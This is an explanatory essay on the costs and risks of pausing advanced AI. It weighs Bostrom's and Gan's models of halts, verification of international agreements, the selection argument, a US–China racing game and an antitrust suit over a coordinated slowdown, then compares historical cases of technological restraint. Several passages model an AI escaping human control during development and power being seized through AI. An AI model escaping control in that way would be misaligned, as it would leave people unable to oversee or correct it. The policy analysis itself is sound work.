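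To stop everyone from building advanced AI, governments have to know where the large computers are and what they are used for. They may also need to know what researchers are working on, which is why the draft treaty includes interviews with them. As chips and methods improve, a smaller computer is enough to train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to look in more places. An agency that began by visiting a few dozen data centres could end up monitoring universities and small businesses. A government could use the same powers against journalists or opposition parties, and Bostrom fears that this could push the world in a totalitarian direction.

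An exemption to the halt could also concentrate power. If a government stops civilian AI work but lets the military continue, the most capable systems end up in secret programmes with little democratic oversight. Bostrom thinks this would make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI's help. An international ban without exemptions could avoid this problem, but it would need stricter enforcement everywhere.

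The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on how companies use their computing power applies to all of them equally, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. A dishonest government could more easily abuse a system in which outside assessors judge how dangerous each company is, because nobody can prove that a harsh judgment was biased. Yet the group thinks that well-run risk assessments would be the best way to regulate AI, because companies would have to slow down only when that made people safer.

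No government has ever enforced a halt like this, so these fears rest on reasoning and on how states have used other powers. Advanced AI could concentrate power too, since whoever controlled a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any inspectorate. A short halt would add little to governments' existing powers while training still requires huge data centres. The danger would be greater if the halt lasted for decades and people could train advanced AI on cheap computers.

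### A pause that never ends

Governments might also keep extending a pause that they meant to be short. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still distant, so people wait a little longer. Suppose governments agree to a two-year halt, with a 90% chance of renewing it each time it expires. The halt then has a 39% chance of lasting at least twenty years, but less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. It would become permanent only if renewal became almost automatic.

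Bostrom also describes how a halt could keep being extended without anyone procrastinating. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then others with the same preference will have replaced them. This seems less likely to go on forever, because Bostrom's timing rule implies that people with sixty years left to live should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to about 13%, if research cuts it by a tenth each year.

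How a halt comes about can affect how easily it ends. Bostrom expects a pause designed by technical experts to end more easily than one that follows a mass campaign against AI, which might make the idea of superintelligence unacceptable. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, warns that a political backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. If voters support such a ban because they are angry about lost jobs, progress in alignment would give them no reason to stop supporting it.

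One safeguard is to agree in advance on what would end the halt. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop when tests find dangerous abilities and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. But a threshold that nobody can reach, or that nobody knows how to measure, would make the halt permanent. Bostrom suspects that sensible criteria would be hard to state precisely.

Another safeguard is to give the halt an end date. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would pause from 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers" and want people to benefit from AI while avoiding the risks.

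Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, suggests that a general halt might end too soon. He imagines two countries that agree to stop when one is six months behind the other. At first, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated, so the other would have time to find out and respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years catching up would take less than six months. The countries therefore need more and more inspections to trust each other. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to them. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, but if they cost twice as much, the countries won't sign it. He assumed these costs and benefits for illustration, so the exact months mean little, but the problem would apply to any pause in which chips keep accumulating.

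A general halt seems more likely to collapse early than to become permanent as long as several countries can build advanced AI, because each can break the agreement to get ahead. Bostrom agrees that competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He is more worried about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over when the halt ends.

### Three kinds of pause

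These dangers don't apply equally to every pause. Bostrom compares three kinds.

The leading developer can use its lead to pause and take extra precautions. This needs no inspectors or new laws, and the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He finds this option relatively attractive, but the current lead would allow a pause of only a few months.

Because a government moratorium can last longer, it can also last too long. It could also create pointless bureaucracy and exempt the military. In theory, a government could do better by allowing AGI once it meets safety standards, but it would then face the problem of writing precise criteria.

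An international prohibition could delay advanced AI the longest. It could also cover military projects, and inspectors could check for violations. But if it worked, nobody anywhere would be developing advanced AI, so a permanent halt and an oppressive enforcement system are more likely than with other kinds of halt.

Longer pauses also leave more time for chips to accumulate. All this favours a short pause, unless safety researchers need years to make AI much safer.

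### What extra time buys

Gan's paper on risk ceilings considers a regulator who wants to promise that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly limit, about 1.6% for each of three companies, and that no advance in AI will arrive more than a year late. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

Without any safety research, the final system in the scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to bring it below the limit. With all of a company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole effort would take a little over 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to a year. If research were only half as productive, it would take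 about 34 months, and no policy could meet both the danger limit and the 30-month deadline.

The policy with a year of safety research before development resumes cuts the risk from 75% to 8% if research is only 69% as productive as assumed. At the assumed productivity, the risk is 2%. Both promises hold in either case.

Making AI safer this way leaves customers without AI services until development ends after 30 months, because safety researchers keep all the computing power that development doesn't need. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as assumed, the company could do seven and a half months of safety research first instead of a year and keep serving customers after that. Customers would then lose only 4%, and the risk would again be about 8%. So it would be very useful to measure how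 productive safety research is before designing a pause.

A rule could slow development by leaving only about 8% of computing power for improving AI. If that rule turned out to be useless, it would raise the chance of catastrophe in this scenario by about five percentage points.

The 75% risk, the one-year deadline and the figure for research productivity all rest on the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. It estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, and guessed that a strict system of risk assessments would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treats this system as a one-year pause and calculates how productive research would have to be to reduce the risk that much in a year. Because he assumes that a year's pause would help, his numbers can't be evidence that it would. He says that they are not estimates.

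### Should the pause come early or late?

In Gan's main scenario, early months of delay reduce risk more than late ones. Early on, the AI is fairly weak, so keeping it for another month adds little danger, and what researchers learn makes every later model safer. Near the end, the current model is very dangerous and few later models remain to benefit from the research. After about month 16 of the 18, pausing for another month adds more danger than it removes. A one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 15% if the company used its usual research computing power for safety.

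Bostrom, like the supporters of a surgical pause, wants to pause late. He and Gan differ partly over what "early" means. Bostrom's pause begins when AGI is ready to launch. Gan's 18 months begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, which members of the AI Futures Project expect between 2027 and 2030, so Gan's result is not an argument for stopping today.

Bostrom and Gan also make different assumptions about research. Bostrom expects it to speed up greatly once researchers can study the real system. In his main scenario, Gan assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that everything researchers learn from weak models also works on strong ones. He then tries a version in which research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early lessons stop working. In that version, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to about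 month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

The remaining difference is how dangerous it is to keep an advanced AI while people study it. In Bostrom's main models, an AGI can do no harm until its developers launch it, so during a late pause people face only the ordinary risks of dying. In Gan's scenario, a model can escape human control while the company is still working on it. The monthly risk of catastrophe starts below 0.5%, but by the end it reaches a level that would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. The case for a late pause is much stronger if developers can reliably contain the system they are studying.

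The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowing to come late, because smarter AIs could help with alignment and because going too fast is more dangerous by then. But it warns that governments may change their minds before then, or that AI may pass the dangerous point before everyone agrees that it has reached it. In Gan's scenario, AI gets through the upper half of its range in the last three months. Officials who needed three months to agree on a pause would have to start talking when AI was only halfway through that range.

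## What happens if only some developers stop?

Suppose three companies are equally likely to launch superintelligence first. A launch by the most careful one has a 5% chance of ending in extinction or irreversible loss of human control. The chance is 10% for the second company and 30% for the third, so the average is 15%. The most careful company is also the most worried, and it decides to stop. The other two are now equally likely to be first, and the average rises to 20%.

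This is the selection argument against partial restraint. The developers who care most about safety are the likeliest to stop, which leaves the lead to those who care least. The argument has four premises:

1. The rivals carry on.
2. They are less careful.
3. They can catch up with the developer that stopped.
4. It is worse if they win.

The example also assumes that the remaining companies don't become safer when a competitor stops. If losing a competitor slows them down, and they use the extra time to make their systems a quarter less dangerous, the average falls back to 15%.

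### Do the others carry on, and are they less careful?

The first premise currently looks plausible. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. That November, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model for at least six weeks. Google had released four new models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But six weeks is too short to show how rivals would react to a company that stopped for years.

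The second premise is harder to check, because any developer can think of itself as the careful one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends heavily on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters a lot who builds AI. But Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that both companies were "gambling with our lives". If the most careful company's launch carried a 25% risk and the least careful one's 30%, it would make little difference which of them launched first.

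A careful company might also make its rivals more careful. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, other companies become more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top. A company that had stopped hiring could hardly take part. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes others race too. He thinks that even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are far too low, and that it could set the same example from second place.

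### How long does a lead last?

Amodei estimates in Freedom Bunker that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a developer with a six-month lead may be able to stop for longer than six months before a rival catches up.

In his model, a follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

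T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was G/(a + δG) months behind. If four fifths of its progress came from copying, T is about twice that, so a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. If it copied nothing, the lead lasts six months. In a fuller version of the model, where computing power keeps growing, a follower that copied nothing but had as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The closest rivals of a company that stops alone may have nearly as much computing power as it does, so it may have much less than a year before they catch up.

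Nobody has measured how much followers copy. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time, so his model can't confirm that estimate. *America First* proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on what American companies have already made public. If the share is large, American companies might be able to slow the whole field without losing their lead, though the essay calls this speculation.

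Copying also weakens the selection argument, because a careful leader that keeps building speeds up its careless rivals. In Gan's main example, copying initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. A leader that wants time for safety research could therefore try to make copying harder, for instance through better security. Halving the rate of copying would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

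### The argument about China

For countries, the fourth premise concerns both how safely the winner would build advanced AI and what it would do with it. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI, that they have a substantial lead in computing power, and that they shouldn't help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that, in the second part of the essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

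The strength of this argument depends on how likely China is to take the lead and how bad that would be. Suppose a good launch by the United States is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the United States races, it launches first with a 20% risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 80 on average. If it pauses for a year, its risk falls to 10%, but there is a 30% chance that China launches first with a 20% risk. Pausing is then better only if a good launch by China is worth more than about 71. But if the chance that China launches first is 10%, pausing is better even if a good launch by China is worth 0.

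People who fear a global dictatorship will rate a Chinese launch of advanced AI poorly. People who mainly fear losing control of AI will see less difference between a Chinese launch and one elsewhere, since a system that escapes human control is equally dangerous wherever it was built. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, belongs to the second group. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports her view that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might control them both. She wants the two governments to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models.

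*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* lists other dangers that Amodei has described, such as AI propaganda that governments and companies use to manipulate people, and swarms of armed drones that decide whom to kill. An American government or company could also misuse AI in these ways. An American victory could therefore leave people less free too, though this doesn't make the two countries equally dangerous.

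A race can also make both sides worse off. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, compares the AI race to a footrace with a great prize for the winner and a punishment for the loser. If the runners have no other choice, they should run as fast as they can, but cancelling the race looks better if they can agree to it. A country that is far ahead may prefer to run anyway, since it expects to win. When two countries are nearly level, either could lose, so both have more reason to cancel. A small American lead therefore makes stopping alone riskier but an agreement more attractive.

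### If everyone builds because others will

Any developer can make the selection argument, as Elon Musk did when he joined the race, and some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. If each developer builds because it expects the others to, they all build and their expectations prove correct.

Gan uses a game between two countries that explains why this is hard to escape. Each country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4. If both pause or both build, they share control equally. If only one builds, it gets all the control. Building costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, in which both lose everything, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one builds and 40% if both build. A country that builds alone therefore gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2. The table gives one country's results for each combination of choices:

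| | The rival pauses | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country builds | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Building is better for each country whatever the other does. So both build and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country is right that stopping alone would make it worse off, but that is not an argument against stopping together.

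Each country would gain by breaking a promise to pause, so a promise isn't enough here. An agreement can work if each country is likely enough to catch the other cheating while there is still time to respond. A cheater gets 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, but only 1.0 if the other finds out and starts building again. Keeping the agreement gives each country 2.5, so cheating is worse on average if the chance of detection in time is above 32%.

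The result also changes if building is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country builds or both do, and the other numbers stay as they are. If that chance is above 34%, a country does better by pausing with its rival than by building alone. Neither would then cheat if it trusted the other to pause, so they would need reassurance more than a threat. Above 70%, a country should pause even if its rival builds, because the downside of joining in would outweigh the value of its share of control.

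This supports Katja Grace's argument against racing, but only if both governments believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 80% and the other at 10%, the first stops and the second builds, as the selection argument implies.

### An agreement gets harder to verify

Even two countries that both want an agreement have to keep checking on each other, and this gets harder as they accumulate computing power. In Gan's model, a follower that cheated at the start of a joint pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, but one that cheated after a year would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

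Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project are therefore fast enough at first but too slow a year later. To deter cheating after two years, they would have to find secret projects at about twice the original rate. Countries closer to each other in computing power have even less time. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, deterring it would take 2.7 times as much inspection from the start, and the countries wouldn't sign the agreement at the assumed cost.

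The countries could make the agreement last longer by also requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. The pause would then be worth more to both, so they would be willing to pay for inspections for about 25 months instead of 19. They could also speed up inspections on a schedule, or agree on an earlier date to resume. Amodei's condition for any deal with China is similar. NPR quotes him as saying a deal needs "ironclad verifiability" or has to be so limited that cheating wouldn't be a mortal military threat.

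Gan also estimates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophic failure or escapes human control. The results depend on what happens when one country reaches the model's final level of AI, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main version, that country then ends the danger from the other's AI, for example through a defensive intervention. In the alternative version, the other country continues developing AI until it reaches that level too.

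| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both carry on until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| The leader alone follows a monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |

In the main version, a joint pause of 12 months gives a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 29% from the leader pausing alone. A leader that can stay ahead for a year therefore doesn't need to wait for its rival's agreement. The benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and after 36 months the risk is 2.3%.

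A country can also make things worse by restraining itself, as happens under the monthly risk limit. The limit slows the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. People then face two very dangerous systems instead of one. So the timing of the leader's slowdown matters as well as its size.

The low risks in the first column depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk, because in the model the follower learns about safety only half as fast. Sharing safety research then lowers the risk substantially. If the leader pauses alone for a year and the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk falls from 94% to 47%.

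The other assumptions matter too. The six-month gap and the 75% risk from a single country at full speed are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the values in the game are illustrative. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it during the pause. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats for three years while the leader waits doesn't reach the final level first. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to reach that level at full speed, the agreement lasts about as long as before, but the risk after a two-year joint pause is 26% instead of 7%.

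The game also uses a 40% risk from racing, compared with 80% in the simulation. At 80%, the leader would rather let a cheating rival go ahead than join a race that would probably end in disaster, so its threat to race doesn't deter the rival. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of joint safety research have lowered the risk, and the agreement then works only until about month 10. But if the risk from a single country going at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation is worth too little to justify inspections beyond the first few days. Cheaper inspections may therefore matter as much as persuading governments that AI is dangerous.

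### Would a freeze protect the leading companies?

Companies can get into the same trap as countries, but an agreement among them to slow down could also reduce competition. When the heads of several leading AI companies said in September 2026 that they supported slowing down, smaller developers told NPR that this would lock in the leaders' advantage. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, said his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few companies that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal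 Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to a leader or go out of business.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the selection argument. If only the leaders stop, the others catch up and nobody's advantage is locked in. If everyone stops, the leaders keep their advantage, but no careless rival overtakes them. A limit that applied only above the capability of today's best models would let smaller companies catch up before they had to stop. That would answer most of Bellamy's objection, but it would also put more companies at the most dangerous level, where one of them might break the rules.

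Safety rules can favour large companies even without a freeze. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calling Amodei's proposals for audits and risk assessments "regulatory capture". He argues that the makers of small specialised models can't absorb the fixed costs that big companies can. Exempting small models would reduce this problem, but safety advocates point out that people can download some small models and remove their guardrails.

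The political scientist Dave Karpf adds that Anthropic was calling for restraint while it was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues against leaving the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The smaller companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

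### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and the heads of the other three responded in support. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety.

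Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, which asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies discuss certain safety questions, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

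SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law. In the same month, a group of nonprofits sued Meta and four of the same defendants for the opposite reason, asking a court to stop them from developing more advanced AI at all (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

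If the subscribers win, companies could still slow down, but each would have to decide alone, and the selection argument applies most strongly to that form of restraint. Legislation would avoid this problem because it could bind every American developer, including those that would never volunteer. In his second essay, Amodei called it "the only way to ensure universal compliance", but Ya Libnan noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his first. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so dealing with them would require a treaty or a long enough lead over them.

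## What did holding back cost with other technologies?

Societies have held back technologies before, and researchers have tried to measure the results. Katja Grace uses such precedents to argue that slowing AI is possible, but they also give some idea of the harm restraint can cause or prevent. Closing nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident probably killed thousands of people, while a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is preventing millions of skin cancers.

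### Japan without reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and within 14 months Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies burned imported coal, oil and gas instead, and household electricity prices rose by up to 38%. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because they used less heating.

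They used monthly records from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014. Before the accident, some regions got 44% of their electricity from reactors and others almost none, so prices later rose much more in some cities than in others. The estimate has three steps:

1. When the price rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity.
2. Each day below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.7%, compared with a mild day.
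3. A 10% price rise made that effect of freezing weather about a third larger.

From this they calculated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere had similar weather and reacted the same way.

Neidell and his co-authors compare this with the accident itself. The newspaper Tokyo Shimbun put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232, and researchers expect about 130 from radiation. But closing the other reactors couldn't undo that accident, so a fairer comparison is with the accidents the halt prevented. To save 4,500 lives, the halt would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years, or one that was much worse.

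The government also ran campaigns to save energy. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, mainly because people used less air conditioning on extremely hot days. The Japan Times (2023) gives the paper's estimate as about 7,710 premature deaths a year. Neidell and his co-authors found no clear effect of prices on deaths in hot weather, but their method was designed to separate the effect of prices from that of the campaigns, so the two results could both be right. If they are, the campaigns caused more than six times as many deaths each year as the higher prices did. The government might have avoided many of these deaths without restarting any reactors, for example by urging old people to leave their air conditioning on.

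Japan never permanently banned nuclear power, but apart from two reactors that ran between July 2012 and September 2013, none restarted until August 2015. According to *Transition from fossil fuels to nuclear and renewable energy*, only 12 of the 33 reactors that could still operate had restarted by the end of 2023, and two more followed in late 2024. Stricter safety rules and public worry had kept most of them idle for over a decade.

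### Germany's coal

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors after Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, trained a machine learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Without the reactors, Germany burned more coal and imported more electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

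An earlier version of their study put the cost higher, at $12 billion a year. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) breaks this down into $8.7 billion for 1,100 extra deaths, $1.8 billion for carbon emissions and $1.6 billion for more expensive electricity. It puts the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste at less than $200 million a year. On those figures, the closures would break even only if nuclear power were about 60 times as dangerous as people usually estimate. With the lowest published cost, it would still have to be more than ten times as dangerous.

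Defenders of the policy say this leaves out its effect on renewable energy. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that closing reactors led to more investment in wind and solar, which made clean energy cheaper around the world. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, replies that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power through 2019, even after accounting for the additional renewables.

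Later data suggest that the extra emissions were temporary, though the later wind farms couldn't undo the deaths already caused by coal pollution. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compared Germany with an average of other European countries that had nuclear power, weighted to match Germany's emissions before the policy. Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher than this average for years, but the gap began to narrow in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023. The researchers think better planning could have reduced the early harm.

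### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in approving the rice.

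An option-value calculation found that India's delay over Golden Rice made sense only if the crop's costs seemed to be at least $199 million a year. Because this figure is inferred from the delay, it indicates how much the opposition mattered, but not whether its fears were justified.

Their estimate of lost life also assumes that the rice was ready for farmers from about 2000. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists didn't announce a much richer one until 2005. In later field trials, some varieties yielded less than ordinary rice. The researchers Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover therefore blamed much of the delay on breeding problems rather than activists. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court stopped its cultivation in 2024.

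### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that some pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. She was first worried about reports of nerve damage, and later also asked what it might do to a fetus. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases were American, some of them caused by samples that Merrell had given to doctors.

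Merrell had hoped to start selling the drug in March 1961, so Kelsey prevented about nine months of sales. Thalidomide harmed perhaps 5,000 babies in West Germany over four years. The United States had about four times as many births, so nine months of sales at the German rate would have harmed nearly 4,000 American babies. This figure is rough, since sales of a new drug take time to grow.

Her decision also had an indirect downside. In 1962 Congress responded to the scandal with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists blamed part of the decline on other causes, because fewer new drugs were appearing in Britain too. Refusing thalidomide was clearly right, but it's harder to say whether the law that followed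 did more good than harm.

### The ozone layer

Refrigerators and spray cans used to contain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, and later to end it. The NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which production grew by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost two thirds of its ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

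These figures probably overstate the benefit of the treaty, since governments were unlikely to have let CFC production grow for decades while people got sunburned within minutes of going outside. But CFCs stay in the air for many decades, so a later ban would have come too late to prevent much of the damage. The treaty was fairly cheap because manufacturers found substitutes.

Cheating was also easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. Air samples pointed to eastern China as a major source, and emissions soon fell again. Biological weapons are much easier to hide. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. In 1979 one of its laboratories accidentally released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

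### Seven months without certain experiments

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists largely complied, although the letter had no legal force.

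The halt ended about seven months later, in February 1975, when some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most work on condition that riskier experiments took place in more secure laboratories and used bacteria too weak to survive outside. They kept the halt on the riskiest experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health issued official rules in June 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, after the feared accidents had not happened.

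Companies used recombinant DNA to make human insulin, which reached patients in 1982. Even if the 1974 halt to some experiments and the rules that followed delayed it by a year, most diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. The benefit of the halt is less clear, since the experiments turned out to be safer than many scientists had feared. But nobody knew that at the time, and the halt gave scientists time to agree on precautions.

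This pause was easy to end, partly because Berg's letter named particular experiments and called for a meeting early the following year, so researchers knew when they would reconsider. Those who had stopped also wanted to resume. The public was harder to convince. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the riskier research at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, until a panel of residents decided that it could go ahead with extra safeguards.

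### Deaths that nobody sees

People tend to underestimate the harm from holding back a technology because it is harder to see than an accident. Everyone saw Fukushima on television, but no one can tell whether a particular coal plant caused a particular German's death from heart disease. Deschenes thinks this helps explain why 81% of Germans still supported the nuclear phase-out in 2015. The Toulouse School of Economics compares the situation to transport, where a plane crash causes more outrage than the roughly 3,000 deaths on French roads each year.

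People also tend to overlook the disasters that holding back prevents. Nobody can identify the Americans who would have been born with damaged limbs if Frances Kelsey of the FDA had approved thalidomide. Doctors know how dangerous the drug was only because other countries sold it. If every country had refused it, people might now cite Kelsey as an official who kept a useful sedative from patients.

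Officials can expect more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because the victims of a harmful drug can come forward. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. Companies have the opposite incentive, because they can measure the sales they lose to a delay but may never learn which accidents it prevented.

We can judge restraint best when some people hold back and others don't. With AI, comparing the two groups might show what benefits restraint gives up. If one country banned AI in medicine and another didn't, researchers could later compare their death rates. But we couldn't learn about extinction the way American doctors could learn from what happened in Germany, because an AI launch that killed everyone would leave no one to make the comparison.

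These cases are also probably not typical. People remember thalidomide because it ended in disaster elsewhere, and economists study nuclear closures because power plants keep good records. We can't estimate how likely restraint is to be right for AI by counting how often it was right in such a small and unusual sample.

### How similar is AI?

Japan is the most useful case for critics of a pause. Turning off reactors there killed people by raising their heating bills, a danger unrelated to radiation. Neidell and his co-authors use this to criticise the precautionary principle for ignoring the dangers of the alternative. Advanced AI, like electricity, would have many uses, so going without it might cause harms that nobody thought to look for. Thalidomide, by contrast, was only one of the sedatives available to doctors.

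But Japan and Germany shut down plants that were already working, and economists could measure what those plants had produced. Neidell and his co-authors point out that running an existing reactor is cheap but building a new one is expensive, so their results are a stronger argument against closing plants than for building more. Most proposals to pause AI would let people keep using current models, so they are closer to a decision not to build new reactors. The loss from a pause would depend on what the new models would have done.

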